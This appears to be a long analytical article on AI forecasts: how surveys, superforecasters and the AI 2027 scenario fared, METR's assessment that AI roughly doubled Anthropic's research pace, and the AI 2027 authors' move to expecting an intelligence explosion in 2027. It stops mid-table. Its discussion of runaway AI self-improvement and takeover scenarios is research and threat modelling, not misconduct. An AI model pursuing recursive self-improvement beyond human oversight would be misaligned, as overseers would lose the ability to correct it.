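| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
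| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The pooled median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it depended on when people happened to reply. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and somewhat above it among those who answered afterwards. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that participants also became more optimistic on other questions.

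The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4x growth from the figure participants saw. The same growth from the year-end figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8x.

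Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. This isn't a proper test of calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same outcome and one surprise could make all their ranges wrong. It does show that revenue surprised even people who had allowed for a good deal of uncertainty.

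AI 2027 was more accurate than the survey on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. Its forecasts for early 2026 were within three points of the 2025 result on Cybench and within eight on OSWorld, while the survey's were off by 20 and 13. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, after o3's announcement and with a few more months of data than the survey had, so the comparison somewhat favors them.

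Doing well on such questions is weak evidence of being right about automation. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still expect human-level machines to take a long time, if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

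### Superforecasters, experts and company heads

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from a wider range of people over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company heads had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever company heads predicted within six months took between six and 18 months.

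Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts people as superforecasters if they placed in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's tournament in at least one year or have a very accurate record on a public forecasting site. The Forecasting Research Institute started this panel (LEAP) in June 2025, and much of Todd's evidence comes from it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

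Todd compared the groups' forecasts with the outcomes and judged how early or late they were, but did not compute one score for every group. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed that by July.

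The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

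Scoring these forecasts in October 2026 is biased towards finding underestimates, because many of the questions run to the end of December. A forecast that is too low fails as soon as events pass it, while one that is too high stays open until the deadline. Todd says his own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. The apparent underestimation could therefore shrink somewhat by the end of the year, although forecasts that events have already passed will remain too low.

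Forecasters' relative accuracy also depends on whether errors are measured in years or as ratios. If something predicted within six months takes 18, the prediction is off by a year and by a factor of three. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years early and four to five times as fast as he expected. The company heads look far more accurate than forecasters like Todd and the panel when errors are measured in years, but only modestly more accurate when they are measured as ratios. Progress ran at 70–90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4, though that is an average in which fast and slow predictions partly cancel out.

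Company heads also do much worse under a rule that gives no credit for near misses. Of the five prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only one came true, the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's forecast about code. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. This strict rule is better for anyone who has to act on the predicted date, while Todd's approach is better for learning how fast AI is progressing.

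The choice of questions also favours optimists, because mathematics and revenue are two of the areas where AI advanced fastest. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right but gives this little weight in the ranking. A comparison based mainly on the wider economy could put the superforecasters near the top.

### How bad the superforecasters' record is

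A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts, supports the low ranking of superforecasters on AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts in the field had given them 24.6%. For an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

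All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the failures were not independent. Across all topics, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters did so by less. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the experts predicted 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to expect less change in general, which helps their accuracy in slow-moving fields but hurts it in AI.

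LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 superforecasters and experts both expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Todd's ranking describes forecasts made mostly in 2025, so the same people may do better from now on.

### Errors by type of measure

| Measure | AI 2027 | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
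| Benchmarks | Somewhat too high | About right in the AI Digest survey, too low on LEAP |
| Revenue | Slightly too low for 2025, much too low for 2026 | Too low |
| Public attention | Much too high | Too high in the AI Digest survey |
| Research speed-up | Too high for 2025 | Hardly any forecasts |

The benchmark forecasts differ largely because different people answered. The AI Digest participants expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, answering LEAP's questions more than half a year later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and that was high for the panel. People who already took rapid progress seriously were much more accurate on FrontierMath, but the same outlook led them to expect too much on SWE-bench Verified.

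The optimists underestimated revenue too. AI 2027 predicted that the largest company's revenue would be $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Revenue forecasts can miss by more than benchmark forecasts because benchmark scores stop at 100%, while an error in a growth rate compounds. A forecaster who expects revenue to triple every year when it actually grows 4.8x will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.6 after two.

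Some survey participants expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the public's list of national problems in 2025, but neither raised it much. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

There is almost nothing to compare AI 2027 with on research automation, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues were among the few who had put a number on the research speed-up for 2025. The 2025 survey came closest by asking about OpenAI's own risk rating for model autonomy, which covers the ability to self-improve. Participants gave a 65% chance that the rating would rise from low to medium, and it did. But a company's risk rating doesn't measure how much faster its research is going. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest added uplift to their survey for 2026, announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so other people's forecasts of it can be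 compared once the year ends.

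## METR's assessment of research speed inside Anthropic

AI 2027 and other forecasts had estimated how much AI would speed up research at the labs, but for most of 2026 the only evidence to check them against was staff polls, code counts and informed guesses. For Anthropic in spring 2026, this evidence gave labour uplifts ranging from 1.55x to 4x. On 5 November METR published an assessment that drew on Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was by then the main reason.

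### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

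The data included scores for models Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out one useful record, the date when most employees got access to a model. With those dates, METR could put unreleased and public models on the same timeline and see whether progress had continued after the last public release. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's scores. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

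METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose where a redaction affected an important finding, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

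These terms protect reasonably well against Anthropic dictating the verdict, but much less well against an honest mistake by METR, which other researchers would normally catch by checking the evidence themselves. The risk of such a mistake is larger than usual here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

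### The AECI trend

The main public evidence is the trend in Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. Such an index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Epoch AI found that several measures of capability, including its own index, had already sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Much of METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, falls after that change, so the 1.9x is an increase over a pace that was already faster than before.

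| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, which also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could see one big jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. After a single jump, progress would return to its old speed. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card.

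The range of 1.1x to 2.9x comes from different assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's best model gained 10 points in the year before October 2025 and 19 in the year after. That is a speedup of 1.9x if every point stands for the same amount of progress, but nobody can directly observe how much harder one benchmark is than another. If hard tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, so that each later point is worth only 0.6 of an earlier one, the second year's gain shrinks to 11.4 points and the speedup to 1.1x. If each later point is worth 1.5 earlier ones, the speedup is nearly 2.9x. According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. More data of the same kind would therefore not necessarily narrow the range.

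METR offered two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case part of its later rise was catching up. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined trend a poor measure of Anthropic's real progress. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which fits the first explanation and makes any later pace look like a larger acceleration.

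METR's overall estimate of about 2x relies on more than the AECI, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The published numbers alone would support 1.5x about as well. The case for 2x depends on evidence that METR saw but readers cannot see, and METR's range of 1.3x to 3x fairly reflects how much uncertainty the public evidence leaves.

Even the 2x applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Epoch AI warns that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may not have sped up as much, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, has the same doubt about more complex real-world work. This is a serious limitation for the scenarios, because the last parts of research that AI is supposed to take over, such as deciding which experiment to run, are not well specified.

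### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Faster growth in training compute can speed up model improvement, but METR was confident that it had not caused this acceleration. METR was less sure about other possible causes. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring during the baseline period, so the baseline rate of progress already reflects steady staff growth. Hiring can explain the acceleration only if the company began to add researchers, or better researchers, faster than before.

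METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic had given a similar account of Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, it confidently credited the gains it could identify to human research, because the models available at the time were too weak to have helped much. METR's subjective estimate was that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its view.

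If the total acceleration is 2x, the extra progress equals the old rate, and attributing 80% of that extra progress to AI gives an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.8x. If AI's share were just over half, it would be about 1.5x. At the top of METR's range, a total acceleration of 3x and an 80% share give 2.6x.

The interviews suggest how AI could have such an effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that coding up a single idea could once take one or two days, so some experiments never happened, and that people tried far more ideas with AI. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up by about 12x on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

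If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work (the "labour uplift") by much more than 2x. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report, estimated the size of this uplift. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widened this to 2–3x to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software figure, or 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra suggested a labour uplift of about 10x, though much more or less was plausible.

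Other estimates from 2026 are far lower. Greenblatt's figure for AI researchers was 1.7x in August, and OpenAI staff's statements about what they would give up for their agents implied no more than that. Even without the last step in Cotra's argument, Redwood Research's exponent implies that a 1.8x acceleration attributable to AI requires a labour uplift of 4.2x if algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress, or 5.7x if they account for half. A jump from 1.7x to above 4x within a few months would be very surprising. More likely, the August figure was too low, AI's share is below 80%, or the calculation leaves something out.

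METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot experiment reported on 30 November 2026, suggests that the uplift did rise quickly during 2026. Participants spent eight hours of active work speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

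The pilot didn't require anyone to work without AI, so it avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. But it measured only how much better one model is than another. If Opus 4.6 had sped up this work by 1.5x, Fable 5 would have sped it up by 2.7x. The task is close to ideal for AI because anyone can check a script's running time, so the speedup on a researcher's whole job would be smaller.

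### The objection about research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the usual calculation leaves out research compute, the computing power a lab uses to test ideas rather than to train the finished model. If AI lets researchers prepare twice as many experiments, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them twice as much compute to run them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but faster growth in research compute could still explain it.

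Redwood Research's formula for software progress has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, software progress grows by that factor too, and labour accounts for 55% of the growth and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

This account would also explain most of the gap between the estimates of labour uplift. If research compute rose in step with labour, the same overall speed-up would require a labour uplift of 2.2x to 2.6x, rather than 4.2x to 5.7x. The lower range is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5x from Anthropic's code output. This agreement makes the objection more credible, but it isn't direct evidence, because Tadepalli inferred the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives.

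Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes supporting remarks from METR's interviews. One researcher was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The summary also lists the weak points that Tadepalli conceded. The calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, which is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. If the price rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less research compute, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. For AI's share to return to 80%, however, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute.

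Tadepalli also considered whether Anthropic had been slow to reallocate its compute. This would bring the figure back to 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which is hard to believe of a company that constantly thinks about compute allocation.

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% can both be right, because "due to AI" has two meanings. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute only because AI had made experiments so easy to write, then neither the extra experiments nor the extra compute would have appeared without AI, and AI caused the whole 80%. But if a regulator limited research compute and left the AI in place, much of the acceleration would disappear. Tadepalli concludes this and favours rules that restrict research compute. The lower figure is more useful for predicting what happens when chips are scarce.

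In September, Anthropic proposed that labs publish three measurements: how they allocate compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Compute figures that separated research from training and went back to early 2025 would largely resolve this dispute.

### Bottlenecks

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, including no serious shortage of compute for experiments. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR examined each one and found it unimportant, which would justify more confidence, or just saw no sign of trouble.

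Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had studied whether such bottlenecks would prevent an intelligence explosion. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) separates when AI will automate research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He thought the assessment was strong evidence that automation would come sooner, because AI was better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would keep accelerating.

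Davidson reasons about a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Recent experience made the first step look much stronger to Davidson, because a moderate rise in the capability index had led to a large rise in useful labour. The third step looked slightly stronger, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, had come easily rather than from extra effort.

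A shortage of compute would weaken the second step. According to Davidson, some economists believe that faster labour achieves very little without more chips, and a doubling of progress from labour alone refutes that view. However, he assumed that compute growth had not sped up. If Tadepalli is right that research compute rose along with labour, Anthropic's case does not show the effect of labour alone, and the assessment provides little evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

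Davidson still considered it plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later. Some algorithmic advances may also work only in very large training runs, so progress could slow if companies stopped increasing the size of those runs. He called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubted that society could cope with that.

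### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

On the same day, METR published a review of how Anthropic described the acceleration in its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

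The public wording agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, and a company that suspects its estimate is too high has some reason to round down. But no method used so far can distinguish 1.97x from 2x, and readers of the public version would naturally have assumed a comfortable margin that the private version did not describe.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets its threshold at a factor of 2, for observed or expected progress of which AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

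In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from its current models.

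Anthropic's statement therefore does not confirm METR's estimate. The policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, which is sensible for a safety rule because it then applies before the risk arrives. It is unclear whether the doubling had already happened, since METR's central estimate of the total speed-up, 2x, is right at the threshold and its range extends well to both sides. The answer also depends on how the policy is read. The 2x is enough if AI only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but if AI has to account for all of it, METR's estimate of 1.8x from AI falls slightly short.

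### Who was surprised

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The team's earlier scepticism makes its conclusion somewhat more trustworthy, since the team was not looking for evidence to confirm a belief in acceleration. Greenblatt's forecast looks much too low beside METR's central estimate, though METR would not have found 1.3x surprising.

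Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, changed his views very little. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in a system card six weeks earlier, and people inside the labs had been warning of short timelines for months. He thought anyone who changed their views a lot should ask why they had discounted those statements. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so it was not unreasonable for outsiders to wait for an independent check.

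Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result holds only if the AECI trend is a lasting change caused mainly by AI and later gains are as easy to find as the recent ones. The AI Futures Project took the assessment as a sign that events were ahead of its scenario.

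METR studied only Anthropic, and its figure of 1.4x for all developers together is a reason not to apply the 2x figure to the rest of the industry. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could check METR's reading of the redacted evidence, which nobody outside METR and Anthropic can currently do.

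## How the AI 2027 authors revised their timelines

In December 2025, the AI 2027 authors published a model that forecast the full automation of coding several years after 2027. In November 2026, they expected AI to take over all AI research in 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Each forecast is one author's estimate for one milestone, and mixing them up makes the changes look larger or smaller than they were.

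| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, around publication | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | SC: 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | AC: late 2029 | AC: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC: November 2027 | AC: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR: likely in 2027 | SAR: likely in 2027 |

All the dates except those in the last row are medians.

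### The most likely year and the median

The authors' most likely year was 2027, but their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029.

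Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been 2027 since 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, largely because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real coding. Other members of the team had later medians. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four fifths of the futures the team considered would be slower.

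Unlike a numerical forecast, which can cover many dates, a story has to choose one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview from August, Lifland made a similar point about the fictional AI's goals. He thought the team had given that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific goal would be unlikely. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about the medians to the scenario's web page, but by then many people had taken 2027 as the prediction.

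### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

The AI Futures Model simulates progress both before and after coding is automated in a single model. As effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) grows, AI can do more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments. Both changes speed up the lab's software progress, which raises effective compute further. Each uncertain quantity has a range of values, so the model produces a range of dates.

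The first version used METR's time horizon to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Its forecast date therefore depended heavily on assumptions that titotal had criticised in the older model, above all the one about whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full coding automation about three to five years later than the older model had, in significant part because its authors now expected AI to speed up progress less along the way. In a hypothetical case where an Automated Coder is six years away at the ordinary pace of progress, it would arrive in three years if AI doubled the average pace over that period. If AI raised the average pace by only 20%, it would arrive in five years, two years later.

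The three to five years is the difference between the two models' forecasts, and the authors' own forecasts moved less. Lifland's median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030 when the older model gave December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. At the start of 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, about two years later. His timeline had lengthened by somewhat more than that, because an Automated Coder is easier to achieve than a Superhuman Coder.

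News reports presented these revisions as a single change. The Irish Examiner wrote that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling". Both articles compared a new central estimate with the year the authors had previously considered most likely, which made the delay look longer. "Early 2030s" also obscured a difference of more than two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts.

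Kokotajlo replied on X that their timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and "now they are a bit longer still". That fairly describes his own view, since his AGI median had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, but it understates the change in the model. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its December post with a link to a clarification of how its forecasts had changed since AI 2027. The reporters were mistaken, although naming a scenario after its authors' most likely year was always likely to cause that mistake.

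### The return to earlier dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues opened their April 2026 update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Lifland's new median was roughly the date he had given in 2025 for a harder milestone.

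By August the authors wanted a better basis for their timelines than METR's time horizon. They added two alternatives, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and each author chose how to weight the three methods.

The revenue method assumes that revenue grows exponentially with capability. Revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expected revenue growth to slow soon from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. They then guessed, with little evidence, how large revenue would be when an Automated Coder arrives.

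### How the uplift method works

Lifland and colleagues preferred coding uplift because it is easier to say what an Automated Coder would require. In the simple version, the quantity that grows exponentially is the gain from AI, or uplift minus one. The time until an Automated Coder is:

months = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026 and 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, with the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.6 months instead, it takes 15 months and the Automated Coder arrives in late November 2027.

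The shorter doubling time came from Anthropic's staff surveys. The authors say coding uplift in those surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respected, thought growth was slower.

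The doubling time depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's August 2025 survey gave an average uplift of 1.5x. Between 1.5x and 4x, the gain grows only sixfold, and the same correction gives a doubling time of about five months. A difference of a quarter of a point in an old survey can therefore account for the whole difference between Kokotajlo's figure and the faster one.

Present-day uplift is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the result for new recruits in METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. The highest figure he cited was 4x, from Anthropic's spring poll. The table applies the formula to both figures, with uplift at AC held at 20x throughout.

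| Coding uplift in August 2026 | AC if the gain doubles every 5 months | AC if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Spring 2030 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.5x | October 2028 | March 2028 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | September 2027 | June 2027 |

Varying the present gain across a 75-fold range moves the date by less than three years, which is a strength of the method. Its weakness is that it assumes growth stays exponential from 2x to 20x, a range in which nobody has any data. If the last few coding skills prove hard for AI, growth will slow just before the milestone. The authors instead expected growth to speed up somewhat as AI automated more of the research.

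That expectation helps explain why Kokotajlo's published median was November 2027 rather than May 2028. In the full model, the gain doubles faster as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI's help with research also makes effective compute grow faster. He also moved his median one month earlier because dividing AI 2027's schedule by its pace score had given a date of mid-2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. This agreement is weaker support for the date than it looks, because he chose the settings for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, but admitted that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

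Lifland's median was January 2030. He again added time for unknown mistakes, though less than before, and some for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. He thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%. All three now also stated that their forecasts assumed companies would go as fast as was technically feasible, which they had previously left unclear.

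### The November update

METR published its assessment less than three months later. The authors responded within a week with a post, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. They wrote it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

METR put Anthropic's capability trend at 1.9 times the old rate and AI's share of the acceleration at 80%. On these figures, AI added 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times the old rate, so the AI-attributable acceleration is 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues placed this five months ahead of AI 2027, which means the scenario reaches that acceleration in about April 2027.

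The length of that lead depends on how much of overall progress comes from algorithms, because AI 2027 gives its speed-ups for algorithmic progress alone. If algorithms account for half, a 1.7x overall speed-up requires a 2.4x algorithmic speed-up. If they account for two thirds, it requires only about 2.05x, which is close to what the scenario's lab achieves by January 2027, and the lead would be about two months.

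The new verdict is consistent with the authors' February score of 0.17x for the research speed-up. That score covered 2025, and it was low partly because the scenario's starting estimate was too high.

A rough calculation shows that the speed-up from AI could be far behind schedule one year and ahead of it the next. In one of their November forecasts, the authors assumed that AI had sped up overall progress by 1.2x in May 2026. If the speed-up reached 1.7x by November, the gain grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the speed-up at the end of 2025 would have been only about 1.07x.

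Part of the jump may still come from a change of method. In August, the authors cited Greenblatt's labour uplift of 1.7x, which started from people's work and would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x. The November figure, also 1.7x, started from overall progress and estimated AI's share of it. Nobody has applied both methods to the same month at Anthropic with the full data.

### What the authors now expect

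All the authors now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

Lifland's forecast changed more. He forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, which implies an Automated Coder by then too, because an SAR must also qualify as one. His median for an Automated Coder had been January 2030, so it moved at least two years earlier in less than three months. The authors concluded that pausing frontier development or slowing it substantially was urgent, because they thought companies were not on track to make such a system safe.

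METR's result was unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. The mismatch could mean that either the model or METR's report is wrong.

The model gave a 4% probability that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Suppose METR's report was ten times as likely if that speed-up was real as if it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the model would then raise the probability to only 29%. For the probability to reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely. The authors mostly blamed the model for the discrepancy. That is reasonable, since many of its settings were guesses, but METR's figure for AI's share was also a guess.

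The authors used six methods to forecast SAR.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
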